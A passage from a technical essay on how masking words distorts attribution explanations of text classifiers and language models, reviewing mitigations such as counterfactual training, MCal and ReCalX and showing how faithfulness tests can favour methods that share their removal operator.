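| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 74.16% | 73.76% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 89.66% | 89.72% |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 58.81% | 57.35% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.89% | 92.43% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.96% | 67.76% |

Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average. The confidence intervals overlap on every dataset, but accuracy fell on five of the six, so the drop is probably real.

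One weakness of this recipe is that it never trains the model on texts with only a few words missing. LIME's fit gives most of its weight to copies that keep more than half their words, and leave-one-out uses only copies that keep nearly all of them. A model trained on both intact and half-empty texts will probably handle the cases in between, but they would be easy to include in training.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains the model to handle missing words through masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of each batch intact and masks the other half at a rate drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%. This roughly doubled the number of training passes through the data, and training was unstable on two of the datasets.

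The paper also separates the effect of unfamiliar inputs from the effect of missing information. We usually don't know how accurate the best possible classifier would be on masked texts. But when every word is masked, almost the only information left is how common each class is, so the best strategy is to predict the most common one. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this, which must be due to how they handle the masks. Models trained on masked texts did about as well as this strategy. This is good evidence about fully masked texts, which Shapley values use as their starting point, but a model could pass this test and still handle a half-masked sentence badly.

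### What the model learns to do with a gap

Giving a masked copy its original label may seem wrong when the mask has removed the evidence. If a review has lost the word "terrible", why should the model still call it negative? But the model sees many copies with similar words left, some from positive reviews and some from negative ones. It minimizes its average loss by giving each class the probability it has among those copies:

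$$P(Y=1 \mid x_S) = \sum_u p(u \mid x_S)\, P(Y=1 \mid x_S, u).$$

This is the conditional value function, with the true class probability in place of the model's output. A model that learns perfectly from masked texts therefore produces conditional values directly, like the second network that Frye and colleagues trained.

The two-text language shows what this does to the scores. "San" followed by a mask always has the label 1, and so does a mask followed by "Francisco". Two masks have the label 1 half the time. The best outputs are therefore $p = 1$, $q = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, and the Shapley values from the earlier formula become

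$$\phi_{\text{San}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1 - 1 - 0.5) = 0.25, \qquad \phi_{\text{Francisco}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1 + 1 - 0.5) = 0.25.$$

The scores no longer depend on the starting weights or other chance details of training. But they are the conditional scores, so they have the same drawbacks, such as leave-one-out scores of zero for both words.

Training won't remove every accidental influence on the explanations. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that it eliminates the influence of the random seed. We could test whether it reduces that influence by training several models with different seeds and checking whether their explanations agree more than those of standard models.

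Deletion causes another problem in training. If we delete "not" from a negative review that says "not good", the text becomes identical to a real review that says "good", but its label is still negative. If there is one such copy for every nine genuine positive reviews that say only "good", the best predicted probability of a positive label for "good" is 0.9 rather than 1, even on the genuine reviews. A mask token avoids this because it marks where a word is missing. Hase and colleagues recommend deletion as one of three suitable operators, along with mask tokens and blocked attention. But they used blocked attention for the models on their six datasets, so the accuracy figures above don't measure how much deletion would reduce accuracy.

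### Language models with gaps in their context

A model that writes text has a similar problem when we ask which earlier words led it to choose the next one. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 is trained to predict each word from all the words before it, so its training doesn't include contexts with gaps. When the researchers gave it only the word "the", placed anywhere but at the start of the text, its top prediction for the next word was another "the".

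In principle, a language model can work out the right answer for an incomplete context. To predict the third word from the first alone, we average over every possible second word $k$:

$$p(y_3 \mid y_1) = \sum_k f(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2 = k)\, f(y_2 = k \mid y_1).$$

Here $f$ is the model's output on a complete context. Vafa and colleagues call a model compatible if its outputs on incomplete contexts match such averages. Computing the averages directly is impractical because the number of terms multiplies with every missing word. Vafa and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to predict the next word from random subsets of the context. Hase and colleagues describe this as equivalent to counterfactual training with blocked attention.

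Vafa and colleagues tested this on an artificial language in which we can calculate the correct answers. Each text has 17 random zeros and ones, an equals sign, and then whichever digit was more common. If a model is given only three of the digits and all are ones, it should give a final 1 a probability of 0.79, which is the chance that at least six of the other 14 digits are also ones, making 1 the more common digit. Standard training and training with missing words produced models that were equally good on complete texts, but only the model trained with missing words gave the right probabilities on incomplete ones. This is stronger evidence than an accuracy gain because it shows that the probabilities improved, and attribution scores are calculated from those.

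Fine-tuning also stopped GPT-2 from repeating "the" and didn't harm its predictions on complete contexts. Vafa and colleagues then used the fine-tuned model to search for the smallest set of earlier words that leads to the same prediction. They start with no words and repeatedly add the one that most raises the probability of the predicted word. In a sentence about the US Supreme Court, "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" were enough for the model to predict "constitutionality".

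This search mostly tests very short fragments, so it would make little sense with a model that can't handle them. On one set of prompts, its explanations averaged 7.1 tokens, compared with 14.5 for the best of six gradient and attention methods. It also completely avoided an irrelevant sentence in 43% of cases, compared with at most 13% for the other methods. But the comparison applied every method to the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show how much the fine-tuning contributed. The search also looks directly for short explanations, which gives it an advantage on length.

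### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Retraining is expensive for large models and impossible for people who don't have the weights. MCal, a method by Sridhar and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged. It corrects the model's outputs on masked inputs to remove missingness bias, the shift towards particular classes that masking causes.

MCal works on the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. If $z$ is the list of logits for $m$ classes, the corrected logits are

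$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is an $m \times m$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $m$ numbers. For a question with four possible answers, that makes only 20 numbers to fit. MCal chooses them so that the corrected prediction on a masked input $x'$ matches the model's own prediction on the intact input $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(W, b) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[\text{CrossEntropy}\big(R(f(x')),\ \text{Class}(f(x))\big)\Big].$$

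Counterfactual training uses the correct labels, but MCal uses the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. This suits an explanation better, since we want to know why the model gave its answer, and it means MCal needs no labeled data.

Fitting the correction is easy because the loss is convex, so it has no local minimum that is worse than the best one. For one example whose intact prediction is class $k$, and with $u = Wz + b$, the loss is

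$$-u_k + \log \sum_j e^{u_j}.$$

The first term is linear in $u$, and the second is a standard convex function. Because $z$ is fixed, $u$ is linear in $W$ and $b$ apart from a constant, which preserves convexity. Averaging over examples also preserves it. Sridhar and colleagues report that each run of 5,000 steps finished within five seconds. But convexity only guarantees the best correction of this form for this loss, which may not give the best explanations.

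Missingness bias usually depends on how much of the input is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate (10%, 20% and so on) and using the one closest to the input's rate.

They tested MCal on text with Llama-3.1-8B, which answered questions from two medical exam datasets while a placeholder replaced up to 90% of the words. The table shows the remaining missingness bias, where zero is ideal:

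| Approach | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting words instead of using a placeholder | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Retraining on masked texts | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Blocked attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| MCal | 0.001 | 0.009 |

If four answers were equally common on intact questions, a bias of 0.161 would mean that one of them had risen from 25% to about 51%. With MCal, the same answer would rise only to about 27%.

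Retraining barely helped, which is surprising given how well it worked for Hase and colleagues. One reason may be that the comparison favours MCal. Sridhar and colleagues retrained a single model with each word masked half the time, while MCal had a separate correction for every masking rate. They found that MCal with only one correction usually did worse than retraining. The table also doesn't include substitutes from a language model, because the replacement method for text simply deleted words.

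Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial problem in the outputs rather than a deep flaw in the model. The results support this for the overall share of each answer, but not for how the model reads masked text. When the loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each entry of $b$ is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{corrected probability of class } k\big] = \text{share of class } k \text{ among the intact predictions}.$$

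This holds for the examples used to fit the correction, however badly the model handles them. The bias measure is based on counts of the top answers rather than average probabilities, so it may not reach zero. Even so, a low value is weaker evidence than it looks.

Accuracy is a better check because it compares answers question by question. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal preserved or improved accuracy at all masking rates, including on MedQA. Some of this improvement could come from removing a general preference for one answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis saw such a gain when they subtracted each answer's average score.

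The evidence that MCal improves explanations comes from brain scans. After the correction, the regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest better preserved the model's original confidence. For text, the only evidence is a small case study with GPT-4o-mini. In a question about the side effects of a cancer drug, the correction raised LIME's score for "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of the drug's toxicity, and made "suprapubic", which only describes a location, less dominant. The change makes medical sense, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini relied on "hematuria". Sridhar and colleagues say that medical experts need to check the result and that it needs further tests of faithfulness.

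### Correcting overconfidence

ReCalX, the method that Decker and colleagues derived from their work on calibration, makes an even simpler correction. It divides all the logits by a number $T$, called the temperature:

$$f(x; T)_k = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Suppose a two-class model gives many half-masked texts a probability of 0.9, but only 70% of those predictions are correct. A temperature of about 2.6 turns 0.9 into 0.7. ReCalX divides the masking rates into ranges and finds the best temperature for each, using masked examples with correct labels. Decker and colleagues found little benefit from more than ten ranges.

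Decker and colleagues tested ReCalX on images and tables, not text. For a vision transformer with parts of the image blacked out, it reduced the largest calibration error at any masking rate from 0.262 to 0.008. A single temperature chosen on intact images increased the error to 0.306, so calibrating a model only on normal inputs can worsen its calibration on masked ones. With ReCalX, explanations also changed less in response to tiny changes in the images, and the features ranked highest in tables were more useful to retrained models.

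ReCalX and MCal correct different faults. ReCalX divides the logits by a positive temperature, which never changes which class ranks first, so it can't alter missingness bias as Sridhar and colleagues measure it. If 60% of reviews are positive but a classifier gives a fully masked review a 0.2 probability of being positive, no temperature can raise that above 0.5. MCal can raise it to 0.6 because it can also add a constant. ReCalX is better suited to the confident predictions on fragments that Feng and colleagues found, but it applies the same temperature to all texts with the same share of missing words, so making the model less certain about "did" also makes it less certain about "wonderful".

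In a two-class task, these temperature corrections can't change how leave-one-out ranks words. Every altered text has lost one word, so they all get the same temperature and stay in the same order of probability. If removing a comma lowers the output more than removing "great", the comma will still rank as more important. MCal has the same limit if it only rescales and shifts the difference between the two logits. LIME and Shapley values combine texts with different masking rates, so their rankings can change.

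Neither method can recover evidence that the model did not use. If two masked questions produce the same logits, each method gives them the same corrected output, even if one question still contains the decisive symptom and the other doesn't. Counterfactual training changes the model's weights, so it can teach the model to use that symptom.

### Which model does the explanation describe?

Changing the weights also changes the model we are explaining. Suppose the original classifier in the two-text language looks only at the first word. To do well on masked copies, it must learn to use "Francisco" whenever "San" is missing. The new explanation correctly credits both words, but it would be wrong for the original classifier, even though the two classifiers agree on every real text.

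Developers who train on masked texts before release can explain the same model that people use, with only a slight loss of accuracy. But an auditor who wants to know why an existing system rejected an application last month can't learn this from a retrained version or from a separate copy trained just for the explanations. Hase and colleagues object to evaluating explanations with a separate model because it may not reflect the model that made the decision.

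MCal and ReCalX stay closer to the original model because they don't change how it processes the text. Their explanations still describe the model together with the correction, so it would be sensible to report the scores with and without the correction. If a word's score changes a lot, that score depends heavily on how we interpret the model's outputs on masked text.

Counterfactual training needs access to the model's weights, labeled data and enough computing power to train the model, while MCal and ReCalX need the logits, which some commercial services don't provide. MCal also becomes impractical when the number of possible outputs is very large. For a model that chooses the next token from a vocabulary the size of BERT's, $W$ would have about 930 million entries. Sridhar and colleagues suggest using fewer parameters then, for example by rescaling each logit separately.

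Even a model that handles missing words perfectly can't restore the meaning of a broken phrase. In "The old mayor kicked the bucket", masking "bucket" leaves a sentence about a mayor kicking something. A well-trained model would predict that he is probably alive, which is correct for that sentence. Leave-one-out will therefore give "bucket" a high score when used to explain why a classifier labeled the original as a death notice, and it may give "kicked" one for the same reason. Neither word means death by itself, and training on masked text won't make their separate scores show that the meaning comes from the two words together.

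## How can one tell whether a mitigation has worked?

The usual way to check an explanation is to remove the words it ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. But this test also runs the model on texts with missing words, which is what made the explanation doubtful. If the model handles such texts badly, the same fault can distort both the explanation and the test, and the two will then agree.

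Kim and colleagues compared removal operators on the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing its second comma with a padding token lowers the probability of a positive review by 0.089, which makes the comma look important. A test that also inserts padding tokens would measure the same drop and seem to confirm the comma's importance, but a test that replaced the comma with "a" would measure a drop of only 0.002.

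### What the usual tests measure

The deletion metric removes tokens one at a time, from the highest-scored down, and records the model's confidence in its original answer after each step. Pham and colleagues stop when 20% of the tokens are gone and report the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better because it means confidence fell faster. An online catalogue by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists many variants. Some remove the lowest-scored words first, so confidence should stay high. Others start with an empty text and add words.

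Two related tests look at a set of words $E$ that the explanation ranks highest. If $v$ is the model's probability for the class it predicts on the full text, they are

$$\text{sufficiency} = v(D) - v(E), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = v(D) - v(D \setminus E).$$

Sufficiency keeps only the words in $E$ and measures how much confidence the model loses, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness removes the words in $E$ and measures the same loss, so higher is better. Hase and colleagues average both metrics over sets $E$ that contain 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

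In the earlier "not good" example, the classifier gives a negative label a probability of 0.9 for the full phrase, 0.6 for "not" alone and 0.1 for "good" alone. An explanation that picks "not" has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For an explanation that picks "good", the values are swapped, so "not" scores better on both tests.

Sufficiency relies on texts with most of their words removed, where models can behave strangely. For the Tesla question that Feng and colleagues reduced to "did", an explanation consisting of that word alone would have a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the zero we would get by keeping the whole question.

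### The winner depends on how the test removes words

Pham and colleagues showed that changing the test's removal operator can reverse its result. They compared input marginalization with three versions of leave-one-out, which delete a word or replace it with a padding token or an unknown-word token. They then ran the deletion metric twice, once with plain deletion and once with BERT's first choice in place of each removed word. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better:

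| Dataset | How the test removed words | Leave-one-out, deletion | Leave-one-out, padding token | Leave-one-out, unknown-word token | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Deletion | 0.4241 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4732 |
| SST-2 | Replacement by BERT | 0.5065 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.4922 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.2506 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.3912 |
| e-SNLI | Replacement by BERT | 0.3328 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.2816 |

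On both datasets, leave-one-out with deletion scores best when the test deletes words, and input marginalization scores worst. When the test replaces words, input marginalization scores best. On SST-2, the same methods score best when the replacement words come from RoBERTa instead of BERT.

The definitions guarantee part of this result. Leave-one-out with deletion gives its highest score to the word whose deletion lowers the model's output most. The deletion metric starts by deleting the highest-scoring word, so no other method can lower the output more in the first step. This guarantee doesn't extend to later steps, because words interact.

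Input marginalization has a weaker advantage in the other test, because it averages over several substitutes while the test inserts only one. It may also benefit from giving low scores to predictable words. When BERT's first choice for a gap is the original word, the replacement changes nothing. Input marginalization tends to rank such words last, even if the classifier depends on them.

A comparison between two methods is more informative when neither shares a removal operator with the test. For example, the padding-token version of leave-one-out beat the unknown-word version in all four rows of the table and in both tests with RoBERTa, though these six comparisons aren't independent. Neither test inserts the padding or unknown-word symbol, so a shared operator can't explain the result.

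Pham and colleagues argue that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and tests that add words have the same bias in principle, although they measured it only for the deletion metric.

### Scores change when gaps become familiar

Changing the model can affect the test as much as changing the removal operator. Hase and colleagues measured sufficiency for standard BERT models and for models that had gone through counterfactual training, which makes masked texts familiar. These are some of their results for SNLI's sentence pairs, in percentage points:

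| Explanation method | Sufficiency, standard models | Sufficiency, models trained on masked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 |

Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best sufficiency. Parallel local search starts from several random sets and improves them step by step. In the standard models, both methods found small sets of words on which the model was slightly more confident than on the full text. They couldn't do this in the models trained on masked texts, where confidence fell by 14 points even with the best method.

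Hase and colleagues think these scores are easier to optimize when the altered texts are unfamiliar, because more sets of words then push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. Comprehensiveness also got worse for random search on every dataset, by up to 24.16 points. Sufficiency changed much less outside SNLI, possibly because four of the other datasets include a question or claim that the researchers never masked, which left the model some intact text.

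The ranking of the methods changed too. Anchors, which looks for a small set of words that almost always leads to the same prediction, beat LIME by 8 points on the standard models but lost to it by almost 4 points on the models trained on masked texts. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

A mitigation can therefore make explanations more trustworthy while worsening their test scores. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring standard models on the grounds that they seem easier to explain. Comparing scores across two models doesn't show which model has the better explanations, so it is safer to compare explanation methods on the same model.

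### Retraining before the test

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR in 2019 to reduce the part of the accuracy loss that comes from unfamiliar inputs. ROAR removes the highest-scored words and then trains a new model on the altered texts. Because the new model was trained on texts with gaps, a fall in its accuracy is better evidence that the removed words were informative than a fall in the original model's accuracy.

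ROAR can misjudge a correct explanation because the new classifier it trains can learn to use words that the original ignored. Suppose the original classifier in the two-text language uses only the first word. A correct explanation names "San" in "San Francisco" and "New" in "New York". ROAR deletes these words and trains a new classifier on "Francisco" and "York", which are just as easy to tell apart. Accuracy stays at 100%, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible result.

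In 2022, Madsen and colleagues published a recursive version of ROAR for text that addresses this problem. It removes a small share of the words, retrains the model, calculates new scores for the retrained model and removes more words. In the two-text language, the second round of scores would show that the new classifier relies on "Francisco" and "York". Removing these too leaves no words, and accuracy falls to 50%. Redundant words therefore no longer make a good explanation method look bad, but from the second round on, the scores describe a different classifier from the one we wanted to explain.

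ROAR also requires training many models. Pham and colleagues compared two explanation methods and a random ranking at three removal rates, with and without replacement words. They trained five classifiers for each combination, 90 in total. ROAR's result is an average over a whole dataset, so it can't test an explanation of a single decision, as Hase and colleagues point out.

The positions of the removed words can also reveal the label. Suppose a method always gives the highest score to the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one. If mask tokens replace these words, a new classifier can reach 100% accuracy from the position of the mask alone. Under ROAR, the removed words would then appear unimportant, whatever they were.

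F-Fidelity, from 2024, avoids this by fine-tuning the model on randomly masked inputs before testing explanations. Random masks don't depend on the explanation, so their positions can't reveal the label. F-Fidelity also fine-tunes the model only once, rather than once for every explanation method and removal rate. Unlike ROAR, this kind of test can work on individual texts.

Fine-tuning still changes the model. As with counterfactual training, the first-word classifier will learn to use "Francisco" when "San" is masked. Removing "San" then has no effect, so the correct explanation has a comprehensiveness of zero, the same as an explanation that names "Francisco". DFKI similarly warns that random masking during training can improve a model's stability but may make the test less faithful to what causes the model's outputs.

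### Tests that don't remove words

Comparing an explanation with the words that people consider important requires no altered texts, but it measures plausibility (whether the explanation looks reasonable to people) rather than faithfulness. An explanation would score poorly for revealing that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting".

Some researchers now replace most human annotators with a language model. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to rank up to 20 words in each text by their importance to the label. As a check, two people ranked the words in 100 texts from each dataset, and their rankings were similar to GPT-4.1's. But the researchers gave GPT-4.1 only the text and its label, so its ranking can't show which words the tested classifier used.

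DMDINTEL scores words by how they change the patterns in a model's hidden states. On a version of Llama trained to detect hate speech, its ten highest-scored words included 64% of the words GPT-4.1 had chosen, compared with 60% for Integrated Gradients. Joshi and colleagues also replaced the highest-scored words with whitespace and measured the drop in accuracy. Integrated Gradients did better on this test, with a drop of 50.7% compared with 45.5% for DMDINTEL.

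The DMDINTEL paper says that its method always came first or second in the whitespace test, but its figures put DMDINTEL last in four of nine comparisons, with the smallest drop in accuracy of the three methods. These results show that agreement with GPT-4.1 is a poor substitute for a test of faithfulness. They don't prove that DMDINTEL's explanations are worse, because the whitespace test depends on how the models handle whitespace.

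### Why weight randomization is only a first check

One can test whether an explanation depends on the model at all by randomizing the classifier's weights, as Pham and colleagues did. Input marginalization's scores for "hot" and "balloons" failed this test because they stayed near zero after randomization.

But passing the test proves little, because a method that produced random scores would also pass, since its scores would change every time. Greater change isn't always better either. If the new scores were unrelated to the old ones, about half would change sign. On SST-2, 62% of the scores from input marginalization and 71% of those from leave-one-out changed sign. Both are above that level, so the difference between them is weak evidence that leave-one-out is better.

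### Tasks with known answers

Researchers can also build tasks where they know which words should matter. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, inserted the sentence "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems. A good explanation should attribute the model's answer to the original sentences, not the inserted ones.

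One measure is attribution coverage, the share of original sentences that get roughly equal credit. A sentence counts as covered if it gets between half and one and a half times an equal share. In a problem with four original sentences, an equal share is 25%, so a covered sentence gets between 12.5% and 37.5% of the total credit.

Walker and Ewetz also ran a deletion test on the same problems, in which they replaced sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. The table compares two standard methods on two versions of Qwen 3, an open language model. One method uses gradients, and the other replaces each sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, just as the deletion test does:

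| Model | Explanation method | Attribution coverage (higher is better) | Area in the deletion test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | Integrated Gradients | 0.382 | 0.310 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Replacing each sentence | 0.191 | 0.238 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Integrated Gradients | 0.582 | 0.204 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Replacing each sentence | 0.230 | 0.195 |

Integrated Gradients was much better at identifying the original sentences, but the method that used the same removal operator as the deletion test scored higher on that test. This looks like the bias that Pham and colleagues found. The pattern did not hold on Llama 3, where Integrated Gradients did better on both tests with the smaller version and worse on both with the larger one.

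The same experiment also tested ReAGent, which fills gaps with a language model's predictions to avoid unfamiliar inputs. Its coverage was slightly higher than that of the end-of-sequence method on all four models, by between 0.005 (0.196 compared with 0.191) and 0.047 (0.309 compared with 0.262). In the deletion test, ReAGent was slightly better on both Llama models and slightly worse on both Qwen models. The methods may also differ in other ways, so these results only weakly support using plausible replacements.

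Known answers about which sentences matter are based on the task, but a model may solve the task differently. Attribution coverage assumes that every original sentence should get similar credit, but a model may need one number from one sentence and very little from the rest. We can at least check whether the inserted sentences affect the model's answer by removing them all, since this restores the original problem, which is ordinary text.

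*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design with more natural distractors. Each of its 2,000 texts joins a story passage to a science passage, followed by a question that only the science passage answers. The measure adds up the scores of the important words in the science passage and subtracts those in the story. The scores in each text are supposed to sum to 1, and HETA's can't be negative, so its result can't exceed 1. But the paper reports values between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA. These must be on a different scale, so the size of HETA's lead is hard to interpret.

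A planted answer is harder to use for testing how an explanation handles dependent words. If "San" and "Francisco" always appear together in the training data, the builder of the task can't control which one the model will use. To find out, we would have to run the model on "San York" and "New Francisco". For a neural network, the builder can instead use words that sometimes appear apart, but this weakens the dependence the test was meant to examine.

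### How researchers test language models now

Recent papers on large language models still rely on removing or damaging tokens. MExGen's evaluation deleted parts of the input, for example. The three new methods above use other operators, and their authors say little about whether the altered texts are unfamiliar:

| Paper | How the test alters the text | Discussion of unfamiliar inputs in the main text |
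|---|---|---|
| Walker and Ewetz | Replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens | Only as the reason ReAGent uses predicted words |
| Pramanik and colleagues | Perturbs tokens according to their scores | None |
| Joshi and colleagues | Replaces words with whitespace | None |

An end-of-sequence token is an odd choice of neutral filler because it normally marks the end of a text, so a model might treat whatever comes after it as a new text. Replacing the third sentence of a problem with it could then also weaken the influence of the first two, and the test would attribute the whole effect to the third.

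Some of the comparisons by Walker and Ewetz are less vulnerable to this problem. Their method, CAGE, traces influence through the sentences a model has already generated and can use any existing method to calculate the individual links. They compare each existing method with and without CAGE, so the removal operator is the same in both cases. CAGE improved results in all 80 deletion tests in their main tables. It also improved attribution coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, which supports the deletion results because that measure doesn't depend on deleting sentences.

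The tests in Pramanik and colleagues' paper favour their own method, HETA, more directly. One of HETA's three components measures how much the model's output distribution changes when a token is masked. The paper's faithfulness tests also measure changes in that distribution when tokens are perturbed. HETA beats every other method by a wide margin in these tests, but part of the margin could come from this overlap.

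Researchers can instead test the scores by substituting ordinary words. Shilpika and colleagues took the most likely substitutes for each prompt token, enough to cover 90% of the probability, had the model respond to each altered prompt, and measured how much the responses varied. Responses varied little for tokens with scores near zero and more for tokens with scores far from zero, as we would expect from good scores. But this is another case of a shared operator, because the scores and the test both use substitutes that the same model considers likely. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editor-based test is more independent, because a separate model chooses the new words.

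### What a comparison should report

Since the choice of operator can reverse the result, a comparison should name the operator used for the explanation and the one used for the test. It should also report results for more than one test operator, preferably including one that none of the explanation methods uses. For example, a comparison of leave-one-out with input marginalization could add blocked attention to the two tests that Pham and colleagues ran.

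Reporting only an average over operators isn't enough. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) used deletion, blocked attention and mask tokens, but combined the three results into one figure. Averaging Pham and colleagues' two SST-2 tests gives 0.4653 for leave-one-out with deletion and 0.4827 for input marginalization. Leave-one-out has the lower score, so it looks better overall, and the average hides the reversal between the two tests.

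Liu and colleagues' test removes the word with the largest score, positive or negative, and checks whether the model's confidence changes in the direction that the score implies. The deletion metric, sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't check this because they use only the ranking of the words by score. If masking itself lowers the output by the same amount for every word, all the scores rise equally and the ranking stays the same. A correction for missingness bias could therefore fix the scores without improving the results of those three tests.

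The share of words removed also matters. A 20-word text has one word left after 95% removal and ten after 50%, and a model may handle these texts very differently. Reporting results separately for each share would show whether a method's advantage comes mainly from nearly empty texts. Very high removal rates are also less useful for comparing rankings. Pham and colleagues stopped at 30% in ROAR because people had marked only 37% of the words in SST as important, and some texts had as few as four tokens.

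A random ranking is a useful baseline for each operator and removal rate. If removing random words lowers the output almost as much as removing the highest-scored ones, the test mostly measures the model's response to missing words. In the editor-based test, Kernel SHAP did no better than a random ranking on SST-2, which a comparison among attribution methods alone would not have shown.

The evidence for a mitigation is stronger if it also outperforms the original method when the test removes words differently from the mitigation. LIME with BERT's replacements outperformed ordinary LIME on SST-2 even when ROAR deleted the words. Input marginalization, however, outperformed leave-one-out in the deletion metric only when the test replaced words, and came last when the test deleted them.
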